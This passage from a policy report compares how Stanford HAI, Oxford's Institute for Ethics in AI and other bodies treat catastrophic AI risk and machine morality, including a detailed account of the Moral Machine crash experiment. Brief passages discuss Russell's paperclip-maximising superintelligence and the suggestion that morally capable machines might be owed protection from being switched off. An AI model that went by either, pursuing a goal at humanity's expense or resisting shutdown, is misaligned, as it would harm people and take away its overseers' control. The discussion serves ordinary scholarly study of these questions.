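The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, allow outside evaluation and report serious incidents. It also warned that without safeguards powerful AI could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm. Li put her name to the report as an adviser to the governor, so it is better evidence of how her views developed than of HAI's mandate.

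In October 2026, HAI's Rob Reich joined Governor Newsom's AI advisory group to help guide California's new AI safety framework (Pinney, 2026, *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom’s AI advisory group*).

### The institute after the 2026 merger

Landay took charge of the enlarged HAI when Stanford merged it with the university's data science initiative in May 2026. Li became special adviser on AI to Stanford's president and co-chair of HAI's advisory council with John Hennessy, a former Stanford president. Etchemendy stayed on as a senior fellow and adviser. By then HAI had a network of more than 400 scholars and had given out $60 million in grants.

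The new institute's three pillars are discovery in all fields, education, and AI's effect on society. Safety could come under the first or the third but isn't a separate pillar. The humanities are less prominent than they were in the conversation in Li's driveway, although Srinivasan (2026), in *Saying hi to HAI*, argued that the institute has been good for relations between AI and the arts. HAI's largest recent awards, $3.5 million for seven teams in November 2026, went to work in medicine, science, law and education.

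Landay is more worried about time than the founders were. In Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI's Next Era* (2026), he said that the time left to shape AI for the public good had become "much, much shorter". He proposes working faster and at a larger scale, with teams of 20 to 30 people and more computing power. Above all, he wants open code, data and models, because people can't tell whether a system is safe if they don't know what is in it.

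This is a good argument about biased software, since outsiders can inspect an open model and publish what they find. It's harder to apply to catastrophic misuse, because nobody can take back a released model that can help make a weapon, even if researchers later discover the danger. Landay did not discuss that case in the interview.

Safety research at Stanford is also closer to the study of catastrophe than it was in 2019. The four professors' group is now a centre in the School of Engineering with more than 16 affiliated faculty members, including Luby. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026) lists HAI and SERI as affiliated organisations and the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy among the centre's sponsors. In addition to aircraft and cars, the centre now studies the alignment of large language models.

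Mykel Kochenderfer, one of the original four, has become the main link between these groups. He co-directs the centre and is a senior fellow of HAI, where he applies lessons from aviation to the safety and governance of AI. In January 2027 he will also become co-director of CISAC, according to Stanford FSI's *Mykel Kochenderfer to Join the Center for International Security and Cooperation* (2026). His approach is attractive because flying became very safe through small improvements and careful testing, but like AI Now's method, it depends on early failures being small enough to learn from.

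### Promoting what it should examine

HAI's mission begins with the words "to advance AI research", so one could object that it promotes what it ought to examine. Many members of its council stood to profit from AI, and Li had just come from Google. The founders presented Stanford's closeness to Silicon Valley as an advantage because the university could learn from the companies and share its ideas with them. An institute in this position may find it much easier to ask how a hospital should use AI than whether a company should build a particular system at all.

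Crawford came close to this objection when she spoke at HAI's launch. She asked who the "we" responsible for AI would be and which communities it would represent, and she doubted that the private sector could regulate itself. HAI deserves some credit for giving her the platform.

The founders reply that people who want to change a technology have to be present when others design it, because a philosopher who arrives after the product has reached hospitals can only object. Etchemendy added that HAI didn't claim to have the answers and would bring companies, governments and civil society together to look for them. Landay replied in 2026 that universities publish their work openly, so others can check it, while the leading companies often don't.

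HAI's record supports part of this reply, because its researchers do criticise products. In May 2026, Bommasani and others published a study that AI Now could also have published, finding that hiring algorithms could produce racial bias and repeatedly reject the same people. Stanford HAI described it as the first large-scale study of such algorithms in real use.

The reply is weaker on catastrophic risk. Helping to design a safer hospital system means accepting that the hospital should have one, which is usually reasonable. But if a system might be too dangerous to build, the most useful adviser may be one whose institution has no stake in building it. HAI's principle of guiding AI according to its effects would allow its researchers to recommend stopping, but its founding texts contain no example of anything people should not build.

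### The rating

HAI's rating for catastrophic risk is *absent* for its founding years, 2018 to 2020, and *admitted in practice* from 2021 onwards. In the founding years, the founders listed present harms, none of the projects they described dealt with harm to a whole society, and HAI's partner in safety research worked mainly on systems such as drones and cars. Russell's fellowship is the best reason to rate those years higher, since he was already warning about superintelligence, but the fellowship alone doesn't show that he did any of that work for HAI.

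The later rating is based on the safety chapter of the foundation models report, which makes up roughly 2.5% of the report, with some support from Kochenderfer's work. A rating of *Rejected in so many words* would be wrong for any period, because Li said that other risks concerned her more, but never that HAI should not work on extinction risk.

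## The Oxford Institute: AI ethics as a branch of philosophy

Oxford put its institute inside the Philosophy Faculty and invited computer scientists to join, whereas Stanford's founders brought philosophers into an institute that builds AI. The Oxford founders thought that deciding how people should use AI required asking what makes a human life good and what people owe one another.

### The case for philosophy

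In its founding statement for the Institute, the University of Oxford based the Institute's work on human rights and democracy. Rights protect human dignity, and democracy best puts rights into effect. The university took as its model medical ethics, which philosophers had helped create about forty years earlier.

John Tasioulas, a legal philosopher who became the first director in October 2020, also drew a warning for AI ethics from medical ethics. In *Interview with John Tasioulas* (2022), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, he agreed with a colleague that medical ethics becomes thin and bureaucratic when it loses touch with philosophy. He also thought nobody could be an ethical expert on medicine, war, law and the arts all at once, so each researcher would need proper training in a discipline and real knowledge of one field.

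Tasioulas made the case most fully in a lecture at Windsor Castle, published in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Tasioulas, 2023). He thought people in AI had defined ethics too narrowly in two ways. One, encouraged by technology companies, was to think of ethics as self-regulation, meaning promises a company makes to avoid laws. But a law against facial recognition also depends on a judgement about what people owe each other, so ethics cannot be an alternative to law.

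In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Tasioulas (2022) accused Crawford of narrowing ethics in the same way, because she had urged people to "focus less on ethics and more on power". He defines ethics broadly enough that anyone who objects to how a company uses its power is already doing ethics. This is a good reply to the slogan but a weaker one to AI Now's research, since a philosopher who can explain why an imbalance of power is wrong still has to find out, for example, which courts bought the software.

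The other way of shrinking ethics is to treat it as a calculation. Engineers usually give a machine-learning system a measurable goal and have it get as close as possible. Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism does much the same with morality, since it holds that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare in total. In the lecture, Tasioulas raised several objections:

- People's preferences can come from ignorance, prejudice or long oppression, so satisfying them may not make anyone's life better.
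- A good life includes understanding, relationships and achievement as well as pleasure.
- Nobody can survey every option and work out which one would produce the most welfare.
- A large enough total can justify terrible treatment of a few. If enough Romans enjoyed watching lions eat a small number of Christians, the sum might even require it.

He proposed a "humanistic" ethics instead, based on the dignity of each person and on rational autonomy, the ability to step back from one's desires and customs and choose for reasons. According to the abstract of the 2022 essay, this ethics also has a plurality of values, gives weight to procedures as well as outcomes, and makes participation central.

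Tasioulas used a trial as his example of a procedure that matters. Suppose software could write judgments as convincing as a human judge's, more cheaply and more consistently. India has a backlog of 30 million cases, so the benefits could be enormous. Tasioulas thought a defendant would still lose something, because a machine cannot take responsibility for punishing a person. He concluded that people may have a right to a human decision in some serious cases. The argument doesn't depend on the machine making mistakes, so it would apply equally to systems far more capable than today's.

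These arguments support including philosophy in AI ethics more strongly than they support Tasioulas's own philosophical views. Utilitarians, including some who have taught at Oxford, have answers to most of his objections. He accepted that philosophers disagree about these questions, and said his real complaint was that powerful people in AI were unaware of the disagreement.

### What the donor asked for

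The idea of an AI institute came from the donor, Stephen Schwarzman. According to Forbes' *Why Blackstone Cofounder Steve Schwarzman Donated $188 Million To Support The Humanities*, Oxford's vice-chancellor, Louise Richardson, asked him in December 2017 for help with a humanities building. He told her the plan wasn't ambitious enough and asked her to improve it.

Around the same time, Schwarzman was meeting technology founders in China. During a 90-minute bus ride in Beijing traffic, Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, warned him that AI could cause huge unemployment. As the talks with Oxford continued, Schwarzman proposed that its humanities scholars study the ethics of AI. Oxford hesitated, then embraced the idea.

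He gave many interviews when the university announced the gift in June 2019, and jobs came up in most of them. He told Kirka (2019), in *US CEO hands Oxford University $189 million for AI studies*, that AI could "destabilize society if it happens too fast". He told Douglas Belkin of the Wall Street Journal that he wanted an ethical framework to limit disorder as companies introduced AI over the next five to ten years. He described to Forbes a chain of consequences in which people lose their work, tax revenues fall, social costs rise and voting patterns change, until the foundations of liberal democracy are in danger.

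This is a near-term worry about a potentially very large harm. Schwarzman also thought that people could control the technology. In Fox Business' *Blackstone CEO*, he compared AI with nuclear technology, which governments had not allowed to spread "just because somebody wants it to". Li and Etchemendy had made the same comparison that year, but to argue that AI was too diffuse to control.

None of this was about machines with goals of their own. Schwarzman talks about jobs, efficiency and the need to "remember what being human is" in *The Independent*'s article, despite its headline, *Trump-supporting billionaire gives Oxford University £150m to help stop AI destroying humanity*. He did raise a more extreme danger when he explained his earlier gift of $350 million to MIT, imagining someone using quantum computers to break encryption, destroy the electric grid and take control of nuclear codes.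 He was making an argument about computer science and American competitiveness, and Oxford's philosophers were not expected to address that danger.

The University of Oxford announced that the new institute would work on an ethical framework for "developing machine intelligence", automation at work and the use of algorithms. The first phrase is broad enough to cover superintelligence, but the examples around it are health, work and manufacturing.

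When it announced the gift, the university did not publish the terms or say how much of the money was for the Institute. The share was probably small, given the cost of the building. Oxford's general charter for donors offers some indirect evidence about donors' control. In it, the university promises to keep donors informed about recruitment to academic posts they support, but reserves the right to nominate candidates itself.

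The permanence of the posts may have mattered more than the terms. Tasioulas told the Blog of the APA that the Institute's members did not depend on "soft money", meaning short grants that a funder can decline to renew. The Institute planned five permanent academic posts, whose holders could choose research questions that interested them. A professor in one of these posts could start work on the risk of human extinction without asking Schwarzman or anyone else.

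### Seven philosophers and a launch on democracy

Peter Millican, an Oxford philosopher, ran a series of seminars before the Institute had any staff. The first three attracted more than 350 people from over 30 departments. In the University of Oxford's *Ethics in AI*, he wrote that anxieties about killer robots had been joined by "more immediate" ones, such as lost jobs, biased decisions about loans and medical care, and the manipulation of elections. He didn't dismiss the concern about killer robots, but he spent the rest of the paragraph on the other problems.

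The University of Oxford's *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI* lists seven philosophers appointed in 2020: Tasioulas; two associate professors, Carissa Véliz and Milo Phillips-Brown; two postdoctoral fellows, Ted Lechterman and Carina Prunkl; and two doctoral students who had yet to start. They were to work on problems including face recognition, voter profiling, brain-machine interfaces, armed drones and employment. Of the problems listed, only armed drones have an obvious connection to mass killing.

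On 16 February 2021, more than 1,300 people watched the Institute's online launch, whose subject was AI in a democratic culture. According to the University of Oxford, the panellists were Joshua Cohen of Apple University, Hélène Landemore of Yale and Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist who had helped found the Institute. Cohen and Landemore are both known for their work on democracy.

Later appointments broadened the Institute's work but did not move it towards catastrophic risk. By November 2022 it had filled three of its five permanent posts, one of them with Ekaterina Hertog, a social scientist who studies how AI changes domestic work. It was advertising the fourth for a moral philosopher, and Tasioulas expected the fifth to go to political science or law.

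### Bostrom's institute in the same faculty

Oxford's Philosophy Faculty already had an institute that studied human extinction, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, so for about four years the faculty had two institutes concerned with AI. An obvious explanation for the new institute's scope is that it left extinction to the older one, as the Leverhulme Centre could leave it to CSER.

Neither the 2019 announcement nor the founding statement mentions Bostrom's institute or sets out a division of labour. Millican came closest to explaining how the new institute would fit in. He wrote that Oxford's researchers on AI were scattered among many departments, centres and institutes, and were sometimes unaware of one another even when they worked on closely related subjects. The new institute was to bring them into conversation. Read literally, this plan for cooperation included Bostrom's staff.

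The early contacts fit that reading. In January 2020 two researchers from Bostrom's institute opened the second seminar with *2a. AI Governance and Ethics* (Dafoe and Prunkl, 2020), a talk that described the work of the Center for the Governance of AI. Prunkl joined the Oxford Institute later that year. Elsewhere, the AI ethics and AI safety camps were often hostile to each other. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls how the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, new to the field in 2022, learned that people in the two camps "despise each other". The two camps had some contact at Oxford, but a talk and one appointment don't amount to a joint programme.

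Bostrom's institute closed in April 2024. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* attributes the closure to internal difficulties in 2023, including a controversy about Bostrom. In its closing statement, the institute blamed the Philosophy Faculty, which it said had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts.

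If that is right, the freeze began in the year the same faculty was recruiting for the Oxford Institute. The dates alone can't establish that the faculty was replacing one with the other, and it had no financial need to choose, because Schwarzman's gift paid for the new posts.

The Oxford Institute does not seem to have taken over the subject. Around the time of the closure, the Oxford philosophers most clearly working on it were at the Global Priorities Institute, a separate research centre. Oxford FIG, a group that arranged research projects for students, described one of them, Brad Saad, as working on digital minds, catastrophic risks and the long-term future.

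By 2026 other parts of the university were publicly addressing the dangers of advanced AI, including in two pieces in *Expert Comment*. Osborne and Barez (2026) called for better tools to measure the safety of advanced systems. A month later Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) responded to AI companies' warnings about the existential risks of their own products. They argued that the public, which funds the technology, should demand more than promises of economic growth. Mittelstadt and Wachter work at the Oxford Internet Institute, which has moved into the Schwarzman building alongside the Institute for Ethics in AI.

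### Paper clips and practical wisdom

Tasioulas discussed human extinction, but mainly as an example of what goes wrong when engineers do philosophy. In the Windsor lecture, he addressed Stuart Russell's fear that a superintelligent machine with the goal of making more paper clips might exterminate humanity because that was the most efficient way to make them.

Tasioulas objected that Russell defines intelligence only as skill at reaching a goal, so even a serial killer can be flawlessly intelligent. Tasioulas preferred a richer idea that includes judging whether a goal is worth having and which ways of pursuing it are acceptable. The Greeks called this *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, and he thought no algorithm could capture it.

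The best reply to this better definition is that a system able to outplan every government is dangerous whether or not it deserves to be called intelligent. Tasioulas seems to accept Bostrom's point that great ability does not guarantee good values. His view makes the problem look worse, because if practical wisdom can't be written as an algorithm, engineers may be able to build very powerful machines long before they can build wise ones, if they ever can.

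He is more convincing about the remedy. Russell assumes that a safe machine should satisfy human preferences. If some of those preferences are cruel, or if people have learned to want little because they have always had little, a machine that satisfied them perfectly would still do wrong. People who work on value alignment therefore need moral philosophy to decide what to align a machine with.

The lecture doesn't mention longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things we can do. But its objection to adding up welfare applies to the usual argument for that view, which multiplies a small reduction in the risk of extinction by a vast number of possible future lives. Someone who rejects such sums would compare people's claims one at a time. They would say that a patient who will die this week without treatment has a strong claim to help, while a person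 who might live in a million years, and whose prospects we can improve by only a tiny fraction of a percent, has a very weak one. On this view, no number of these weak claims can together outweigh the patient's.

Emma Curran, a lecturer in ethics at the Institute, works on the aggregation and distribution of risk and on our obligations to people in the far future (Institute for Ethics in AI, *Institute team*).

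Even if the objection succeeds against longtermism, most of the case for studying extinction still stands. A machine that killed everyone would kill some eight billion people alive now, each with as strong a claim not to be killed as anyone could have. An ethics of dignity and human rights gives plenty of reason to prevent that, even without counting future people. The remaining dispute is over how likely it is, which philosophers can't settle on their own.

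In November 2022, Tasioulas also told the Blog of the APA that AI was a field "rife with hype and fear-mongering", and that philosophers should resist "speculations that escape the orbit of the feasible". He relied on Oxford's computer scientists to keep the Institute's work realistic. His advice was sensible, but following it requires knowing what is feasible, which was hard to judge in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

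In the same interview he seemed to count AI among humanity's "existential challenges", along with climate change and nuclear proliferation. He wanted informed democratic publics to deal with all of them. A public can only be informed about a danger that somebody has studied, however, so this hope is itself a reason for an institute like his to include catastrophic risk. He was at least willing to argue about it. In November 2023 he sat on a panel with the title *Is the existential threat of AI overhyped?*

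### A new director and new money

The Institute has grown most through its Accelerator Fellowship Programme, which began in March 2025, runs for five years and brings in people from outside Oxford to work on practical projects. The Schwarzman Foundation funds it, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Revolutionising AI Ethics*. The call for 2026 fellows, which the website Opportunities for Africans reposted, had four themes: law and policy, creativity, care and health, and "AI and humanity". Research on human extinction could perhaps have fit under the first or the last.

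The early fellows included Joy Buolamwini, who studies bias in AI systems, and Yuval Shany, a former chair of the UN Human Rights Committee. In October 2026 Shany wrote for the Institute about the Human Rights Council's first resolution on AI, so the Institute has kept its founding interest in human rights. Care is another large subject. In March 2025 an Oxford project held a summit on AI in social care for 150 people, and Caroline Green, now the Institute's director of research, led the white paper that followed.

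The Oxford Institute has a second donor, Brendan McCord, a technology entrepreneur who founded the Cosmos Institute. *From Philosophy to Code* (McCord and Green, 2025) identifies him as a supporter. Philipp Koralus holds the McCord professorship and directs a laboratory that tries to bring philosophy into the design of AI.

Edward Harcourt, a philosopher of ethics and mind, has replaced Tasioulas as director, initially for a 12-month term. The institute's announcement, *Professor Edward Harcourt MBE appointed Director*, does not mention Tasioulas or give a reason for the change. Harcourt was still interim director in March 2026. By August the staff list gave his title as director and did not include Tasioulas.

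Harcourt's questions are even further from the subject of human extinction than his predecessor's. He wrote in *Beyond Regulation* that AI ethics should study how AI changes what people value and how they imagine their own abilities. He also studies whether a machine can tell somebody something, or whether telling requires a relationship between people. Harcourt (2026) warned in *Expert Comment* that critics of AI can use their criticism to hide people's own responsibility for the values these systems embody.

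Safety has nevertheless entered the official mission. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *About the Institute* describes the field as AI ethics "including issues of safety and governance", a phrase missing from the founding statement. In February 2025 Tasioulas hosted Russell for a talk on "provably beneficial" AI, Russell's proposal for keeping very powerful machines under control. By October 2026 Russell, whose idea of ethics the Institute's first director had used as a warning, was a senior fellow of the Accelerator programme, according to the Institute's *Fellows* page.

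### The rating

The Oxford Institute's rating for catastrophic risk is *absent* from 2019 to 2024 and *admitted in practice* from 2025. It only narrowly earns the later rating, which rests mainly on Russell's talk and fellowship, with some support from Curran's research, in an institute with more than a dozen academic staff. Russell's 2019 fellowship at Stanford was not enough by itself to earn HAI the higher rating, but at Oxford he also presented his work on controlling powerful machines at one of the Institute's own events.

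Schwarzman's fear for liberal democracy is the best reason to rate the founding years higher, since this report counts the end of democracy in a country as a catastrophe. That fear does not change the rating, because the Institute set out to study how democracies should govern AI and what rights people have against it, rather than how a democracy might collapse. For the same reason, the Fund's grants on misinformation did not count.

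Tasioulas told philosophers to avoid infeasible speculation and thought that Russell misunderstood intelligence, but he did not explicitly reject long-term risk as a subject. He debated it in public and invited Russell to Oxford to make the opposing case.

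## Which bodies studied whether machines should make moral judgements

The Fund, the Leverhulme Centre and the Oxford Institute all supported work on questions such as whether software may sentence a criminal, ration hospital treatment or choose whom a car should hit in a crash. AI Now and HAI mostly did not address them. These questions would need answers even if no machine could ever threaten humanity, and Tasioulas's objection to machine judges would still apply.

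The five bodies split differently on catastrophic risk than on machine morality. The Fund spent about 1% of its money on work related to catastrophe, but it helped pay for the best-known experiment on machine morality. AI Now wrote about harm to whole societies but left out machine ethics.

### Behaving well and reasoning about right and wrong

The two subjects differ partly because "ethical machine" can mean several things. Four researchers at the Leverhulme Centre, including its executive director, wrote *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018). The paper distinguishes a machine that behaves acceptably from one that can work out what is acceptable. A cash machine that doesn't cheat its users behaves acceptably, but only because engineers have limited what it can do.

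Another example is a system that watches patients on camera, estimates their blood sugar and offers insulin when the estimate exceeds a set level. Its decisions matter a great deal and the estimate is hard to make, but the moral part is a single fixed rule. Deciding whether a care robot should press a reluctant patient to take her medicine is a much harder moral problem, because the duty to protect her health conflicts with the duty to respect her choices, and nobody can write down the right balance for every case in advance.

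Cave and colleagues use the term "machine ethics" only for attempts to build machines that can solve problems like the robot's. Value alignment, as Bostrom and Russell discuss it, is about how machines behave. A superintelligence might do what people want without any moral reasoning, and a car that weighs one life against another needn't be good at anything except driving. Researchers can therefore work on either problem without working on the other.

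The Leverhulme Centre had a value alignment project, about how AI systems behave, and a project on agents and persons, about the status of the machines.

### Forty million decisions about crashes

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors choose what a driverless car should do when it is about to crash. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab opened it in June 2016, before the Fund existed. The Media Lab later received about $6.2 million in total from the Fund. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In the paper, the four authors who were then at the Media Lab acknowledged the Fund's support.

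In every dilemma, one group of up to five characters died if the car stayed on course, and another group died if it swerved. A session had 13 dilemmas, one of them entirely random. The other 12 came in pairs, two each on sex, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of lives. The software also varied whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and which group would die if the car stayed on course. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

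Because all these factors varied at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one, averaged over the others. People were 49 percentage points more likely to spare younger characters than older ones, so when one group or the other had to die, they saved the young about three times in four.

One published dilemma shows how the factors combine. A car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, its three passengers will die: a man, a woman and a boy.

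| Factor | Group it favours | Strength of the preference worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | Neither, since three die either way | Strong |
| Age | Passengers | Strong |
| Obeying the signal | Passengers | Moderate |
| Staying on course | Passengers | Weak |
| Pedestrians before passengers | Pedestrians | Weak |
| Sex | Neither, since each group has two males and one female | Weak |

A car that followed the average preferences would stay on course and kill the three old people. Only the weak preference for sparing pedestrians counts in their favour.

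The strongest preferences overall were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People also tended to spare executives over homeless people, though less strongly. Nearly half a million visitors reported their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and none of these reversed any of the preferences.

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and its respondents gave the young much less priority. The Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America, France and places with French influence. Its respondents gave the young more priority than the others did and had a weaker preference for humans over pets.

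Respondents in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Respondents in countries with greater income inequality treated rich and poor characters more unequally.

### The German rules

In 2017 a German ethics commission on automated driving issued what Awad and colleagues considered the only official guidelines so far on how such cars should make these choices. Its rules put human life before animal life, in line with public preference. They leave open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, but they forbid any distinction by age, which conflicts with one of the three strongest preferences in the experiment.

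The rules might reverse the answer to the brake failure dilemma, because the case for saving the passengers is much weaker if age cannot count. The commission also said that people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it. That seems to rule out sacrificing the pedestrians to save the passengers, unless the pedestrians helped create the risk by ignoring the signal.

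According to Etulain and colleagues, a member of the commission described the Moral Machine research as important to the drafting. This is fairly weak evidence of influence, because it comes from the Media Lab's own report on its grant and the commission finished its work a year before the main results appeared. The age rule also suggests that if the members consulted public opinion, they felt free to overrule it. Awad and colleagues accepted that policymakers may overrule the public, but warned of a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children.

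### Whether crash dilemmas mislead engineers

The Fund's evaluators also list a paper by Basl and Behrends, two of the experiment's critics, among the work that the Fund's grants produced. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, they object to turning a verdict on a dilemma into an instruction for a car. Driverless cars depend on machine learning, so engineers don't write a rule for each situation. They train the software on examples and hope that it will handle new situations well. Adding examples for one situation can change how the car behaves in others.

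In one thought experiment, two programmers argue about how much of a self-driving car's training should cover unavoidable crashes. Both want to save as many lives as possible. One says the car must do the right thing in a crash, however rare crashes are. The other says this training could make the car worse at ordinary driving, and so kill more people.

Suppose a fleet of cars kills 1,000 people a year and faces ten real dilemmas. If training on dilemmas saved two lives in each, it would save 20 people. If it also made ordinary driving 3% more deadly, it would kill about 30 more. Someone who thinks five lives matter more than one might then still prefer the car without this training, even if it occasionally hits five people to avoid one.

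This is a very good argument, and one can accept it without dismissing thought experiments. Basl and Behrends think a dilemma can help test a principle, which engineers should then apply to the whole design. They reject the objection that real crashes are too uncertain for such dilemmas to apply, because a philosopher can easily invent a case in which pulling the switch has only an 80% chance of working. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) also defends such cases, including against the objection that they will never happen.

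Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the format made people appear to want lives treated unequally. The website asked visitors to choose between two groups of victims, so those who wanted the car to ignore age and status could not say so, though they could follow a neutral rule such as always staying on course. When Bigman and Gray changed the format, their results no longer supported the idea that people want cars to prefer some lives to others.

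Another criticism is that the trolley problem is a distraction, which Crawford and Calo came close to saying in 2016. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* says that attention to the problem seems to make experts overlook design choices that matter far more morally.

Awad and colleagues reply, partly on political grounds, that people need to agree on the rules before the crashes happen, however rare they are, because citizens who reject the rules may refuse to buy the cars or allow them on the roads. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* similarly describes the research as a way to help manufacturers and regulators understand what could undermine trust.

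In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, which is addressed to engineers, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan point out that a car distributes risk even when nobody has to die. If it leaves more room for a cyclist, it may move closer to a lorry and put its passengers in more danger. A bull bar, the metal frame on the front of some cars, is a familiar example. It protects the vehicle but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian, whatever the driver decides.

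This reply makes a convincing case that car design needs ethics, but Basl and Behrends never denied that. It is weaker as a defence of using the votes as instructions. Basl and Behrends cite a 2017 paper on a voting-based system for ethical decisions as an example of that mistake, and three of the experiment's authors co-wrote it. The Nature paper is more cautious and says policymakers should not treat the results as decisive, partly because the visitors were not a representative sample.

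### Reasons to build a moral machine

Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre asked whether anyone should try to build machines that reason about moral choices. The Moral Machine's creators mostly assumed that machines would have to make such choices.

The usual reason for letting machines make moral judgements is that cars, weapons and care robots will make morally important decisions anyway. Cave and colleagues accept this argument only where nobody can state a complete rule and the possible situations are too varied to list. A factory system that controls very complicated machinery needs good sensors but no moral reasoning if its only moral requirement is to stop when a person walks in.

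Another reason is that people want explanations. They can judge a program that recommends one cancer treatment by whether fewer patients die. But a program that managed every treatment in a hospital would have to decide which patients came first, and the death rate couldn't show whether it had decided fairly. People would need to know its reasons to challenge them, and those reasons would have to reflect how it actually reached the decision.

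Moral machines might also improve people. A program could point out to someone who cares about climate change that ordering a steak conflicts with her principles. Philosophers might do better work if they had to write their theories in a form a computer could run, because they could no longer avoid the awkward implications. Cave and colleagues concede that some of these benefits are speculative.

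### What could go wrong

The simplest risk is that a machine may make bad moral judgements because it reasons from wrong facts or learns bad principles from bad examples. A mistake that people would forgive in one driver becomes serious when a manufacturer puts it in every car. Hackers or dishonest designers could also use a moral reasoner for bad ends, and if it explained itself well, people might accept the results.

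The second risk depends on a dispute in philosophy. Some philosophers think that all moral values reduce to one, such as happiness. If so, for any two possible actions, either one is better or they are equally good. Others, called pluralists, think that some pairs of actions can't be ranked. If they are right, some dilemmas have no solution for a machine to find, however powerful it is.

People faced with such a dilemma make different choices, but if a company sold a million copies of one program, every copy would make the same choice. Cave and colleagues call this danger "value imperialism", and it could happen without anyone intending it. For example, a car that gave the young as much priority as the Moral Machine's Latin American respondents wanted would offend many people in Japan.

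The next risk is that a machine able to reason morally might deserve moral consideration. Philosophers have based moral status on the ability to suffer, on self-awareness and, in Kant's case, on the ability to reason for oneself about what to do. Cave and colleagues doubt that the machines of 2018 could suffer, but machine ethicists are trying to build the kind of reasoning that Kant thought gave people dignity. If they succeeded, people might have no right to switch the machines off, which would be very disruptive for an economy that relied on them.

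The last and most worrying risk is that people would lose the habit of moral judgement. Automation hides a lack of skill, weakens people's existing skills, and tends to fail in unusual situations, when they need those skills most. Cave and colleagues use the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed after its pilots responded badly to a stall. Nurses who had always left decisions about reluctant patients to a robot might be just as unprepared.

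In the extreme case, officials hand over more and more decisions because the machines have done well, until nobody understands what the machines are doing and people might not even know what would count as a failure. The study of machine morality does therefore bear on harm to a whole society, which in this case requires neither a hostile machine nor a badly specified goal.

### Whether the risks defeat the reasons

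Cave and colleagues conclude that there are good reasons to build moral machines, but that these reasons are not sufficient unless people can manage the risks. They suggest either finding technical and social solutions or passing regulations that limit automated moral reasoning to low-risk uses.

Such regulations would give up most of the benefit of moral machines. The argument for these machines is that they need moral reasoning where duties conflict and situations vary, as in a hospital, and those uses are rarely low-risk. The regulations would still allow a program that comments on someone's dinner, but such a program has little value. The case for the most useful moral machines therefore depends on solutions that did not exist in 2018. The loss of human judgement is especially hard to solve because it gets worse as the machines improve.

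In June 2026 the Leverhulme Centre held a workshop on law-following AI, the idea that developers should design AI systems to obey the law. Cave and colleagues noted that societies already use courts and votes to reach compromises on questions that philosophers can't settle. A system that obeyed the law could rely on those compromises instead of its programmers' opinions, which could avoid part of the problem of pluralism.

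Software that obeys the law would also obey bad laws. In apartheid South Africa, it would have helped to run the population register that AI Now's researchers described. Someone would still have to make the moral judgement of when a system should refuse a lawful order.

### AI Now, HAI and the Oxford Institute

AI Now's founders knew about machine ethics but chose to work on other problems. They campaigned against "black box" software in courts on the grounds of secrecy and bias. A better program could be free of both, so they left open the question of whether machines should act as judges.

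At the Oxford Institute, Tasioulas objected that a machine can't take responsibility for a punishment. No improvement in the software would answer this objection. Because of his view of practical wisdom, he also doubted whether machines could or should make full moral judgements.

A possible reply comes from Cave and colleagues at Cambridge, who suggest that a legal framework might let a machine's owners or designers answer for it, much as companies and states sometimes apologise. They can do so, although they presumably feel no remorse, because they own property that they can offer in compensation and consist of people who can feel remorse. A ministry of justice could then take responsibility for the sentences its software passes. Tasioulas could answer that a defendant deserves a decision from someone who has considered the case, and that a ministry which signs thousands of sentences unread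 has not done so. This objection seems right for serious crimes and much less important for parking fines.

The founders of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) were more interested in making AI intelligent and useful than in whether it should judge right and wrong. Even the safety chapter of HAI's foundation models report is about how machines behave, not whether they should make moral judgements.

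### The ratings

The four labels for catastrophic risk can also describe machine morality.

| Body | Machine morality | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| The Fund | In the founding mandate | Admitted in practice |
| Leverhulme Centre | Admitted in practice | In the founding mandate |
| Oxford Institute | Admitted in practice, from 2022 | Absent until 2024, then admitted in practice |
| AI Now | Absent | Admitted in practice |
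| HAI | Absent | Absent until 2020, then admitted in practice |

The Fund gets the highest rating because its founders included people's moral intuitions about machines in one of its three domains. The work it funded also supports the rating. This includes the Moral Machine, the paper by Basl and Behrends and, according to Etulain and colleagues, a chapter called "AI as a Moral Right-Holder".

The Leverhulme Centre's rating is lower only because its 2015 announcements did not address whether machines should make moral judgements. The Centre did more than any of the others to ask whether anyone should build moral machines at all, and its director, Price, commented on the paper that Cave led. Oxford's rating depends mostly on Tasioulas, but he was the director, and the argument about judges was central to his idea of ethics.

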